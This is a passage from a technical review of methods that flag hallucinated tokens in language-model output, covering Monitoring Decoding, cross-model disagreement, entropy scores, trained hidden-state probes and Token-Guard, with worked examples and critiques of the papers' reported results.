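Unlike the classifiers in the previous section, a second language model can score a token without labelled text or further training. It computes its own probability for the token the generator wrote. If that probability is much lower than the generator's, the generator may be confidently wrong. Chang and colleagues use this comparison in Monitoring Decoding, with a second model that is larger than the generator and that they call the reference model.

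### How Monitoring Decoding works

The generator writes a block of $m$ tokens ($m = 3$ in the experiments). The reference model reads the block and computes the probability it would have given each token in the same place. Both models have to split text into the same tokens for this to work, which is easiest to arrange with two models from one family. The block's score is a weighted sum of probability ratios:

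$$r = \sum_{s=1}^{m} w_s\, \frac{p^*(y_s)}{p(y_s)}$$

Here $p(y_s)$ is the generator's probability for token $y_s$ given everything before it, and $p^*(y_s)$ is the reference model's. A ratio of 0.1 means that the reference model gives the token a tenth of the probability the generator gave it. The weight $w_s$ is 1 divided by the number of answer tokens before $y_s$, so it shrinks as the answer grows. Chang and colleagues justify this by the influence that early tokens have on later ones. (The formula divides by zero at the very first token, so an implementation has to start the count at one or include the prompt.)

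The method then computes an "acceptance probability" and accepts the block if it exceeds a threshold:

$$\min(1, r) > \gamma_0 \sum_{s=1}^{m} w_s$$

The operator sets $\gamma_0$ between 0 and 1. At 0 every block passes, and the method is ordinary greedy decoding.

The left side comes from speculative decoding, a way to speed up a large model in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model accepts each token with probability $\min(1, p^*/p)$ and replaces the first rejected one with a draw based on its own probabilities. The finished text then follows the large model's distribution exactly. Monitoring Decoding uses the same formula but doesn't guarantee this result, because it makes no random draw, scores whole blocks, and takes its replacements from the small model.

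A rejected block goes to a tree search:

1. Take the generator's $N$ most probable tokens as candidates for the first position.
2. Score the candidates with the same function and keep the best $K$ paths.
3. Extend each path with the generator's $N$ most probable next tokens, and again keep the best $K$.
4. When the paths are $m$ tokens long, replace the block with the best one.

With the settings used in the experiments ($N = 2$, $K = 2$), the search scores two candidates at the first position and four at each of the other two. Because the generator writes greedily, the rejected block starts out as one of the paths and can be selected again. The selected path doesn't have to pass the threshold. The search also can't find the right token if the generator ranks it third, however much probability the reference model gives it.

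Ranking candidates by ratio can also favour a token when both models strongly prefer another. Suppose the generator gives "in" 95% and "during" 1%, while the reference model gives them 90% and 4%. The ratios are 0.95 and 4, so "during" scores higher. Ranking by $p^*$ alone would avoid this. The search limits the problem by considering only the generator's top few tokens, but when the generator is confident, even its second most likely token may have a tiny probability.

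### What the threshold test amounts to

The weights appear on both sides of the test. Write $\rho_s$ for the ratio $p^*(y_s)/p(y_s)$. Leaving aside the cap at 1, a block passes when

$$\sum_s w_s \rho_s > \gamma_0 \sum_s w_s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{\sum_s w_s \rho_s}{\sum_s w_s} > \gamma_0$$

So the test is whether the block's weighted average ratio exceeds $\gamma_0$. The overall size of the weights cancels, so the test is no stricter for early blocks than for late ones, despite the weights' stated purpose. They still favour the earlier tokens *within* a block, but that effect fades quickly.

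The cap matters only at the start of an answer. If the count starts at one, the first block's weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which sum to 1.83. Any $\gamma_0$ above about 0.55 then puts the threshold above 1, so the first block fails whatever it contains.

Now take a prefix of 20 tokens and a new block with ratios 0.1, 1.0 and 1.1:

| Token | Weight | Ratio | Weight × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21st | 0.0500 | 0.1 | 0.0050 |
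| 22nd | 0.0476 | 1.0 | 0.0476 |
| 23rd | 0.0455 | 1.1 | 0.0500 |
| Sum | 0.1431 | | 0.1026 |

The weighted average is 0.1026 / 0.1431, or about 0.72. (The plain average is 0.73, so the weights hardly matter.) With an illustrative $\gamma_0$ of 0.5, the block passes, although the reference model gave its first token only a tenth of the generator's probability. It would pass even if that ratio were zero, because the average would still be 0.68. In general, if one of three tokens has a ratio of 0 and the other two have a ratio of 1, the average is about two thirds, so a $\gamma_0$ below that can't catch an isolated bad token.

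This matters because a wrong name may well have a low ratio only on its first token. High ratios can also hide an error. If the generator gives a token 30% and the reference model gives it 90%, the ratio is 3, which is high enough to let two tokens with ratios near zero pass any permitted threshold.

Testing the lowest ratio in the block would fix both problems but cause more false positives. Using the geometric mean would be a milder change. In the example, that mean is 0.48, just below the threshold. Speculative decoding, which tests each token separately, would reject the first token 90% of the time.

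Chang and colleagues cite *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) as showing that the weighted score judges incomplete answers more accurately. But *TreeBoN* applies its weights to a reward derived from a model trained on human preferences, so it is weak evidence that weighting helps with a larger model's probability ratios.

### The ratio measures disagreement

Suppose the generator samples a token at temperature 1, with no top-k cut. The expected ratio is then

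$$\sum_v p(v)\, \frac{p^*(v)}{p(v)} = \sum_v p^*(v) = 1$$

It is 1 for any reference model, good or bad, and for any question. Take the invented probabilities for the year the bridge opened and add two invented reference models:

| Year | Generator | Good reference | Ratio | Bad reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1930 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.67 |
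| 1923 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Expected ratio | | | 1.00 | | 1.00 |

An average ratio near 1 over a long sampled text is therefore not evidence that the text is accurate. Any useful information comes from which tokens have low ratios, but the bad reference model gives the lowest ratio to the correct year.

Monitoring Decoding chooses tokens greedily instead of sampling them, so the expectation doesn't apply to it exactly. If the generator gives a token probability $p$, the ratio of the reference model's probability to the generator's can't exceed $1/p$, which is about 1.05 for a token at 95%. A low ratio for such a token means that the reference model gives it much less probability than the generator does. The method is most useful in these cases, because the generator's own confidence doesn't indicate a possible error.

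#### Correct text with a low ratio

A sentence usually has many correct wordings, and two models can differ on which one is likely. *SelfJudge* (2025) gives the example of a speculative decoder that rejects "It's a strong instrument" because the large model would have written "It is".

In *Judge Decoding*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write answers and checked them with Llama-3.1-405B, accepting a token only if it was the one Llama would have chosen. Llama accepted about two tokens on average before the first rejection. It also rejected much of the text in human-written Wikipedia summaries. Good text can therefore fail a comparison of this kind. But this check is far stricter than requiring an average ratio of 0.5, so we can't infer from it how often Monitoring Decoding flags correct text.

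Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected data in *R2R* that give a rough idea of how much disagreement is harmless. They took 7.6 million tokens written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and recorded where a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have chosen a different token. At each difference, the large model continued from both tokens to the end of the sentence, and a third model judged whether the meaning had changed.

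| Type of question | Top choices differ | Difference changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

More than half of the disagreements were only about wording, so a monitor that flagged every disagreement would have a precision below 50% even if every change of meaning were an error. Some changes of meaning aren't errors, so its precision would be lower still.

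#### Wrong text with a high ratio

If both models learned the same misconception, the ratio is near 1 and the monitor misses the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one collection of benchmarks, two related Llama models agreed in 97% of such cases. Agreement was higher between models that share characteristics such as their developer, and between more accurate models. The link with accuracy is more worrying for this method, because it suggests that better generators and better reference models will share more of their remaining errors.

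The monitor can also miss an error when neither model gives any answer a high probability. If both give the most likely year 30%, that year is probably wrong by either model's estimate, but the ratio of the two probabilities is exactly 1 and doesn't reflect this.

#### How well a second model's surprise detects errors

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests the signal most directly. One model answers a question, and the score is a second model's perplexity on that answer, which rises as the second model gives the answer's tokens lower probabilities. The score uses $p^*$ alone, without dividing by $p$. In the paper's opening example, Llama-3-8B confidently answers that the US entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability.

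They compared this with two alternatives. One is the entropy of the generator's own probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. The other has the second model write its own answer and checks whether the two match. These are average AUCs over pairs in which the second model was at least 5 points more accurate:

| Task | Generator's own entropy | Second model's perplexity | Second model answers too |
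|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA with a supporting text | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA from memory | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

On factual recall, the second model's perplexity was no better on average at detecting errors than the generator's own entropy, which needs no second model. Results varied widely between pairs of models. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA with a supporting text, the AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing. The two models were almost equally accurate on this task, and Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to shared gaps in knowledge.

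The model pairs most like those in Monitoring Decoding did better. In seven comparisons, a larger model scored the answers of a smaller one from the same family, and its perplexity was a better signal than the smaller model's entropy every time, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.94. So a larger model from the same family can still be useful if it has much more knowledge. But the small models had only 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, so they made many errors that a larger model would not. The scores also covered finished answers, which were at most eight tokens long except on GSM8K, so it is still unclear how well the signal works on three-token blocks in the middle of a paragraph.

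### What the experiments found

Chang and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B with the 70B version as its reference model, Llama-3 8B with 70B, and Gemma-2 2B with 27B. They used 409 questions from TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions), 1,200 from TriviaQA, 1,000 from NQ-Open (questions people asked Google), and all 1,319 from the GSM8K test set. An automated judge marked the TruthfulQA answers.

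The table gives the percentage of correct answers with greedy decoding and then with Monitoring Decoding. For TruthfulQA it is the percentage marked truthful.

| Generator | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 38.2 → 44.1 | 64.8 → 72.1 | 36.6 → 40.5 | 24.2 → 27.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 43.6 → 47.1 | 72.4 → 80.8 | 39.6 → 47.4 | 81.4 → 85.2 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 45.5 → 54.7 | 54.0 → 64.6 | 23.0 → 31.0 | 60.9 → 79.9 |

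All twelve results improved, by 3.3 to 19.0 points. The paper's introduction reports larger-looking gains, such as 15.4% on TruthfulQA for Llama-2, because it gives them relative to the greedy score. The answers stayed informative, so the gains on TruthfulQA do not come from evasive replies.

Some of the gains are small for the number of questions tested. Llama-3's 3.5-point gain on TruthfulQA amounts to about 14 answers, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) found intervals of roughly 3 points either way on all 817 TruthfulQA questions, and half as many questions would widen them by about 40%. The consistency of the gains across models and datasets is better evidence than any single result.

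Monitoring Decoding also had higher accuracy than all five comparison methods in every column, but none of the five had access to a larger model. They contrast the generator's layers, have it revise its answer, or combine several of its samples. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the advantage came from monitoring and how much came from consulting a 70-billion-parameter model.

#### How much text it regenerated

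The share of tokens regenerated ranged from 10.1% to 39.2%:

| Generator | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 38.3% | 27.0% | 15.7% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 14.3% | 17.9% | 35.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 39.2% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 14.6% |

The paper's text gives 10.1% as the regenerated share for TriviaQA, alongside an accuracy gain of 11.6%, but its table lists the 10.1% under GSM8K. The 11.6% gain matches the one for Llama-3 on TriviaQA, where the regenerated share is 17.9%.

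Chang and colleagues take the low figure as support for their view that a few crucial tokens cause most hallucinations. The higher figures don't fit that view well. If only a few tokens matter, a method that regenerates more than a third of the text is mostly regenerating text that was fine. Some of this excess comes from the method's design, since one doubtful token makes the search regenerate the whole block of three. The benefit doesn't rise consistently with the amount of regeneration either. Gemma-2 gained 19.0 points on GSM8K with 14.6% of tokens regenerated, while Llama-2 gained 3.3 points with 29.6%.

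On TriviaQA, accuracy rose with the number of candidates $N$, especially from one to two, and levelled off beyond six. With one candidate, the search can only return the generator's greedy tokens. The method beat greedy decoding at every nonzero $\gamma_0$ tested, but the paper does not give the $\gamma_0$ used for its main results.

#### Speed

On one A100 GPU with Llama-2, Monitoring Decoding took 113.78 milliseconds per token, 5.7 times as long as greedy decoding at 19.94. The same table lists Monitoring Decoding's throughput as 18.99 tokens a second, but 113.78 milliseconds per token is 8.8 tokens a second, so the two figures can't both describe the same run. For every other method in the table, latency and throughput agree to within about 1%. If the throughput figure is correct, Monitoring Decoding took only 2.7 times as long as greedy decoding.

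The sampling methods took between 9 and 16 times as long as greedy decoding, but Chang and colleagues timed them with eight samples and measured their accuracy with four. If the time grows in proportion to the number of samples, the faster methods would take about 4.6 times as long as greedy decoding with four samples, compared with 5.7 times for Monitoring Decoding.

The reference model also needs a lot of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, but the GPU in the speed test has only 80 GB. The reference model must have run in compressed form or partly outside the GPU, and either could affect the timing.

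### Two missing measurements

The paper reports neither the precision nor the recall of the flags. They can't be inferred from final accuracy, because a net gain doesn't show how many correct answers the method damaged. Llama-3's 8.4-point gain on TriviaQA is about 101 more correct answers. The method could have repaired 101 answers and broken none, or repaired 201 and broken 100. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to label the tokens in a sample of accepted and rejected blocks, and count the answers that changed in each direction.

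The other gap is the reference model's accuracy on its own. Anyone who can run a 70-billion-parameter model beside the generator can also have it write the answers. If it scores higher alone than Monitoring Decoding does, the case for Monitoring Decoding has to rest on using less time or compute. The obvious competitor is then speculative decoding, which produces the large model's own output faster than the large model can by itself.

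Su, Zhang and He (2025), in *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding*, ran these controls for a related method. Accuracy is the average over six reasoning benchmarks, and all the models are from the Qwen2.5 family:

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 7B alone | 40.4% | 36.8 |
| 32B alone | 49.4% | 14.1 |
| Speculative decoding, 7B and 32B | 48.6% | 18.2 |
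| Their method, 7B and 32B | 52.9% | 17.1 |

Speculative decoding roughly matched the 32B model's accuracy at half the speed of the 7B model. Monitoring Decoding runs at between a sixth and two fifths of its small model's speed, depending on which timing is right. The comparison is rough because the hardware and models differ, but it is unfavourable enough to Monitoring Decoding that the control should have been run.

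The last row shows that a pair of models can sometimes outperform the larger model alone. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) reports the same for systems that switch between a small and a large model token by token, most clearly with an idealised rule for when to switch. Monitoring Decoding may do this too, but its published results aren't enough to tell.

### Later methods that compare two models

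The method of Su and colleagues is almost the reverse of a ratio test, because it rejects tokens on which the two models agree. It intervenes when both models have high entropy and share at least four of their top five candidates. It then sets the large model's probability for the small model's token to zero and draws another token. In their example, both models favour "an", which leads to "an alcohol". Rejecting "an" produces the correct answer, "a diol".

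This targets the case that the ratio misses, in which both models are unsure, but it can't catch an error that both make confidently. The 3.5-point gain over the 32B model may be noise. Speculative decoding should reproduce the 32B model's answers, yet it scored 3.5 points higher than that model on one benchmark and 2.5 points lower on another. These are reasoning benchmarks, so the effect on factual claims is unknown.

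Fu and colleagues trained a small network to predict which of a small language model's tokens would change the meaning from that of a larger model's text, and the large model replaces only those tokens. Their system used the large model for about 13% of tokens and ran 2.8 times as fast as the large model alone, with similar accuracy. The training labels come from comparing whole sentences, so the network can learn to ignore differences that don't affect meaning, such as "let us" in place of "let's". The labels still measure departure from the large model, so the system can reproduce the large model's errors.

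*FutureBridge* (2026) argues that a model's probability for the next token doesn't show which candidate will lead to a better continuation. During training, it changes one token at a time, holds the rest of the text fixed, and scores how well each candidate fits what follows. A small ranking model learns these scores and chooses among candidates from both models. These scores would avoid the problem with "in" and "during", because they don't reward a candidate just for being unlikely under the generator.

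None of the papers on these systems repeats the original experiment, and neither do two 2026 papers that were well placed to do so. *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) criticises Monitoring Decoding for its overhead and for the mismatch between the two models' distributions, but leaves it out of the main comparison. Sun tested 15 methods for making answers more truthful, but not Monitoring Decoding. The most similar method Sun tested is contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that a strong model rates higher than a weak model does. On 100 TruthfulQA questions, it raised the share of truthful answers from 66% to 93%, but the share that were both truthful and informative fell from 59% to 57%. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised that combined share by 12 points on 200 questions, without a second model.

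Bachmann and colleagues keep the large model but do not rely on its probabilities alone. When they forced Llama-3.1-405B to begin with "The capital of France is Berlin", it went on to correct itself. The model's activations after it reads a wrong token therefore contain information about the error that the token's probability does not. They collected 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, marked the mistaken tokens by hand, and trained a linear classifier on those activations. They used the classifier to decide which tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model to accept. The two models together ran up to nine times as fast as the 405B model alone and kept its quality on most benchmarks.

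## Scoring from the generating model's own signals

Using a reference model means running a second network, but a monitor can instead read the next-token probabilities and internal activations that the generator already computes, with almost no extra computation. The activations of one layer for one token are a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Monitors that use the probabilities need no training, while those that use hidden states usually need labelled examples but tend to find more of the errors in long answers.

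### Token probability and entropy

The simplest risk score is a low probability for the token just written. Papers often report this as perplexity, which for a single token $t_i$ is one divided by its probability:

$$\text{PPL}_i = \frac{1}{p(t_i)}$$

Entropy uses the probabilities of all the possible next tokens:

$$H_i = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability. Here are both scores for four invented cases:

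| The generator's probabilities | Token written | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932: 50%, 1930: 30%, 1923: 20% | 1932 (correct) | 2.0 | 1.03 |
| The same | 1930 (wrong) | 3.3 | 1.03 |
| 1930: 95%, 1932: 4%, 1923: 1% | 1930 (wrong) | 1.05 | 0.22 |
| "opened", "was", "is", "spans": 25% each | opened (fine) | 4.0 | 1.39 |

In the third row, the generator has learned the wrong date, so it gives that date a high probability and both scores are low. In the last row, the generator is choosing among four sound ways to continue the sentence, and both scores are higher than for any of the years. A threshold low enough to catch the wrong date in the second row will therefore also flag the harmless word "opened". Entropy also doesn't depend on which token is drawn, so the right and wrong years in the first two rows get the same entropy score.

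Wording matters less when the answer is only a name or a date. On short trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues found that entropy reached an AUC of 0.94, slightly above the 0.92 of their simplest trained monitor. On long answers from the same model, entropy reached only 0.74. The trivia test was also easy, because it kept only questions that the model got right or wrong all five times.

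Uncertainty also tends to fade after the first token of an error, as Snel and Oh found. One remedy is to carry a high score forward to the tokens that follow. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) found that in RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, 90% of tokens that followed a hallucinated token were also hallucinated, compared with 0.6% of those that followed a non-hallucinated one. Itkin's detector uses this pattern but reads the text in both directions, so it can't run in that form on an unfinished answer.

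### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads hidden states. The probes of Obeso and colleagues give each token an item score, which is the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity, such as an invented name, date or citation.

#### Labels from web search

Obeso and colleagues started from about 25,000 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. The prompts cover areas such as law, medicine and history, and some ask for biographies or research references. Claude 4 Sonnet then read a model's answers, picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. Every token in an entity takes the entity's label, and tokens outside any entity count as correct. The labels contain errors, which limit both the training and the test.

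#### The formula

The basic probe is a weighted sum passed through a function that turns it into a probability:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$, taken about 95% of the way through the generator's layers. Training sets the constant $b$ and the weights $\mathbf{w}$, which number 8,192 for Llama-3.3-70B. A weighted sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12.

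The generator computes a token's hidden state only when it processes that token to predict the next one. A score based on that hidden state is therefore available one step late, but it needs no extra run of the model. Unlike entropy, the score can also depend on which token was sampled.

#### The loss

An annotated span is often longer than the error in it. If the span is "opened in 1930", the words "opened in" are fine. Training every token towards the label "hallucinated" would teach the probe to flag harmless words, so Obeso and colleagues combine two penalties:

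$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_s \text{BCE}\Big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\Big)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is $-\ln p$ when the label $y$ is "hallucinated" and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is "correct". The first sum covers all tokens and sets the weight $w_i$ to 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 for the rest. The second sum covers spans and uses only the highest score in each span $s$.

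Suppose the date is wrong and the tokens "opened", "in", "19", "3" and "0" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token penalty is 6.4, and 72% of it comes from the low scores on "opened" and "in". The span penalty is only 0.1 because it depends only on the highest score, which is already 0.9. If the date were correct, the span penalty would be 2.3, and the probe would have to lower that highest score to reduce it. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the weight from the token penalty to the span penalty. The probe therefore learns from every token at first and can later concentrate on the one that contains the error.

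#### Adapters and their side effects

A linear probe can use only information that the generator's hidden states already contain in a convenient form. The stronger version also trains low-rank adapters, which add a product of two thin matrices to the generator's weight matrices. This changes the hidden states so that errors are easier to detect, but it also changes what the generator writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues mix a second loss into the first:

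$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)L + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}$$

They tried both the ordinary next-token prediction loss and the KL divergence as $L_{\text{reg}}$. The KL divergence measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities are from the original's. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's.

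| Version | AUC on long answers | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no adapters | 0.85 | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.89 | 63.4% | 35.9% |
| Adapters, next-token loss, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.89 | 67.4% | 34.4% |
| Adapters, KL divergence, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.89 | 71.2% | 52.8% |

The strong KL penalty keeps nearly all the gain in detection and does no measurable harm to the answers. But most of the paper's main results, including those for the 70B model, use the setting in the third row. Before quoting those figures for a deployed monitor, it is worth checking that the generator still writes as well as before.

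### How well the probes detect errors

These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the recall at a 10% false positive rate. The model writes long factual answers for LongFact, long medical answers for HealthBench, short answers for TriviaQA, and solutions to mathematics problems for MATH. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated samples.

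| Test | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 0.65 / 0.24 | 0.60 / 0.26 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.91 / 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| MATH | 0.69 / 0.32 | 0.79 / 0.40 | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.65 |

On LongFact, the linear probe finds more than twice as many hallucinated entities as entropy does at the same false positive rate. Even the best probe misses 28% of them. The test gives the monitor each entity's location and uses the highest score inside it, so flags on the words between entities don't count as false positives.

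The MATH result is surprising because the probes were never trained on mathematics and the solutions contain no entities to label. It suggests that the probes learned something about correctness in general. The researchers also quoted sentences back to the generator and asked whether they contained a hallucination. This was much less effective on long answers, with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.68, than on trivia, where the AUC was 0.81 to 0.89.

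#### Transfer between lengths and models

Linear probes trained only on short answers, which are easy to label, don't work well on long ones. Their AUC on long answers stayed about 0.10 below that of probes trained on long answers, however many examples they had. Probes trained on long answers transferred better, coming within 0.05 AUC of the short-answer probes on short answers.

Transfer between models was better. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five models, then tested it on text written by the other four. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text. Probes on larger models did better, and all the probes found errors more easily in text from smaller models.

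If the probes mainly detected the generator's own uncertainty while writing, they should work much worse on a different model reading the same text. The results fit better with a model recognising false statements as it reads them, which would also explain why probes work better on larger reading models. The probes could instead have learned that some kinds of detail, such as page numbers, are usually invented. But performance was similar across dates, people, organisations and other types of entity, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

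#### False relations between real entities

Many false statements mention only real entities. One of Llama-3.1-8B's answers in the test set blames the US Senate's failure to ratify something on opposition from Senator Henry Jackson. The Senate and Jackson are both real, so if the claim is wrong, the error is in the connection between them.

The labelling instructions partly cover this, because they count an entity as correct only if it is right in its context. The labeller also sometimes marks a whole clause. But half of the annotated spans are five tokens or shorter, and the method doesn't ensure that a false "because" gets a label. Obeso and colleagues name relational errors as the main limit of their approach and don't report recall on them separately. The probes also aren't designed to find statements that contradict a supplied document.

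### Why another study found entropy useless

An AUC of 0.71 isn't good, but it is clearly better than chance. However, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* that neither probability nor entropy could reliably separate true claims from false ones in long answers.

The researchers had Llama-3-8B answer 200 LongFact prompts and split its answers into single claims. The same model then searched Google and judged whether the results supported or contradicted each claim. This gave 2,394 true claims and 223 false ones, and the researchers compared the false claims with 223 of the true ones. They explain the failure by saying that the probability of a claim's tokens reflects confidence in how the claim is worded rather than in whether it is correct.

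Averaging over whole claims doesn't fully explain the difference, because Qin and colleagues also tried the single least probable token, the single highest entropy, and entity tokens alone. Their sample of 223 claims of each kind should also have been large enough to detect a true AUC of 0.71 easily, since a useless score would have an AUC within about 0.05 of 0.5 in 95% of samples.

Two other differences seem more important. First, Obeso and colleagues score an entity by its own tokens, whereas a claim may include several entities, some copied from the question, and its least certain token may have nothing to do with the error. Second, Qin and colleagues count as hallucinations only claims that the search results contradict, while Obeso and colleagues also count details that the labeller couldn't verify. These details are often obscure, and a generator is likely to be unsure of obscure details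 whether or not they are true.

A third experiment supports the first of these explanations. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) used the same kind of entity labels as Obeso and colleagues, on LongFact answers from Qwen2.5-7B, but reported results per token. Entropy had an AUC of 0.51 and perplexity 0.46. If the ordinary words between entities are included, entropy's AUC falls because entropy is also high where correct text could have been worded in several ways. So entropy helps somewhat in judging an entity the monitor has already found, but very little in judging an arbitrary token.

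The studies agree that hidden states contain more information about whether a claim is true than the model's output does. Qin and colleagues' probe, a classifier that reads hidden states, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false claims) of 74.4%, compared with 69.9% for asking the model "True or False?". The model reached 76.1% after fine-tuning to answer that question, and 79.6% when the training added explanations and related questions. When the probe was trained on LongFact and tested on biographies, it scored 71.1%, slightly below the 72.3% for asking the model. All of these methods judge a finished claim, so the figures don't apply to a monitor that reads half a sentence.

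Probes don't always perform best, though. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared them with measures of output confidence in seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. Output confidence had the higher AUC in every model above 410 million parameters, by as much as 0.157. The probes could flag a question before the first token of the answer, which is an advantage, but it also handicapped them in the comparison because they couldn't take into account what the model went on to write.

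### Token-Guard: hidden states without labels

The probes need thousands of labelled answers. Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, try to avoid this with a fixed formula. For each candidate token $a$, the score is

$$F(a) = \lambda\,\cos\!\big(\mathbf{h}_a, \bar{\mathbf{h}}\big) + (1-\lambda)\,p(a)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_a$ is the candidate's hidden state, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far, and the cosine measures how closely their directions match. For the first token, the average comes from the prompt instead. Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6 and drop candidates that score below 0.4, so a higher score means a more trustworthy candidate.

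#### Coherence or truth?

Suppose the generator has learned the wrong date and gives 1930 a probability of 60%. Years are similar kinds of token in the same position, so assume that all three have a cosine of 0.8. (These numbers are invented.)

| Candidate after "opened in" | Cosine | Probability | Score | Passes 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 | Yes |
| 1932 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes |
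| 1923 (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.51 | Yes |
| marmalade | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.12 | No |

The score removes "marmalade" but ranks the wrong year first. When the cosines are equal, the score ranks candidates by the generator's probabilities. Here, 1932 would need a cosine 0.2 higher to rank above 1930, and nothing in the formula ties the cosine to the date the bridge opened. Any candidate with a cosine above 0.67 passes, even if its probability is zero.

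The formula can also help an error spread. Once the system accepts 1930, that date's hidden state becomes part of the average, and a continuation that fits 1930 may then look more coherent than one that fits 1932. So the score measures whether a token fits the text and whether the generator gives it a high probability.

One of the failures reported in the paper resembles this example. A passage on Greater Manchester gives the population as 0.2% Buddhist and 0.1% Sikh, and the question is which religion is least prominent. Token-Guard answered "Buddhist" instead of "Sikh". Both words fit the passage equally well, and choosing between them requires comparing the two percentages.

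The paper also offers a proof that the method reduces hallucination, but the proof assumes that the score measures how likely a token is to be factually wrong, which is in doubt. In the proof, tokens with high scores also become less probable, whereas the method keeps them.

#### Results and ablations

Token-Guard then groups accepted tokens into segments and scores each segment by its token scores, the smoothness of its hidden states and its similarity to the prompt. Segments that score above 0.75 pass, those between 0.55 and 0.75 get up to three local repairs, and the rest are dropped. Finally, Token-Guard assembles segments into complete answers and scores these for consistency and agreement with knowledge sources. If no answer passes, it outputs "cannot answer".

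Zhu and colleagues tested Token-Guard on seven sets of questions, most of which supply a passage containing the answer. The average F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, rose from 28.3 to 51.0 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 44.3 to 54.0 with Qwen3-8B. The best competing decoding methods reached 34.7 and 45.8, respectively. Self-RAG, which retrieves documents, averaged 51.8 with the Llama model, slightly ahead of Token-Guard.

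To find out which parts matter, they removed one at a time and averaged F1 over two of the test sets:

| Version (Llama-3.1-8B) | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Full Token-Guard | 56.2 |
| Without final assembly and checking | 52.1 |
| Without segment scoring | 49.7 |
| Without the special prompts | 43.9 |
| Without token scoring | 37.3 |
| Original model | 29.5 |

Token scoring helps the most. When the prompt contains the answer, staying close to the prompt is a reasonable strategy, and a coherence score can favour text that does so. The gain is therefore evidence about faithfulness to a source, and there is much less reason to expect it when the model answers from memory.

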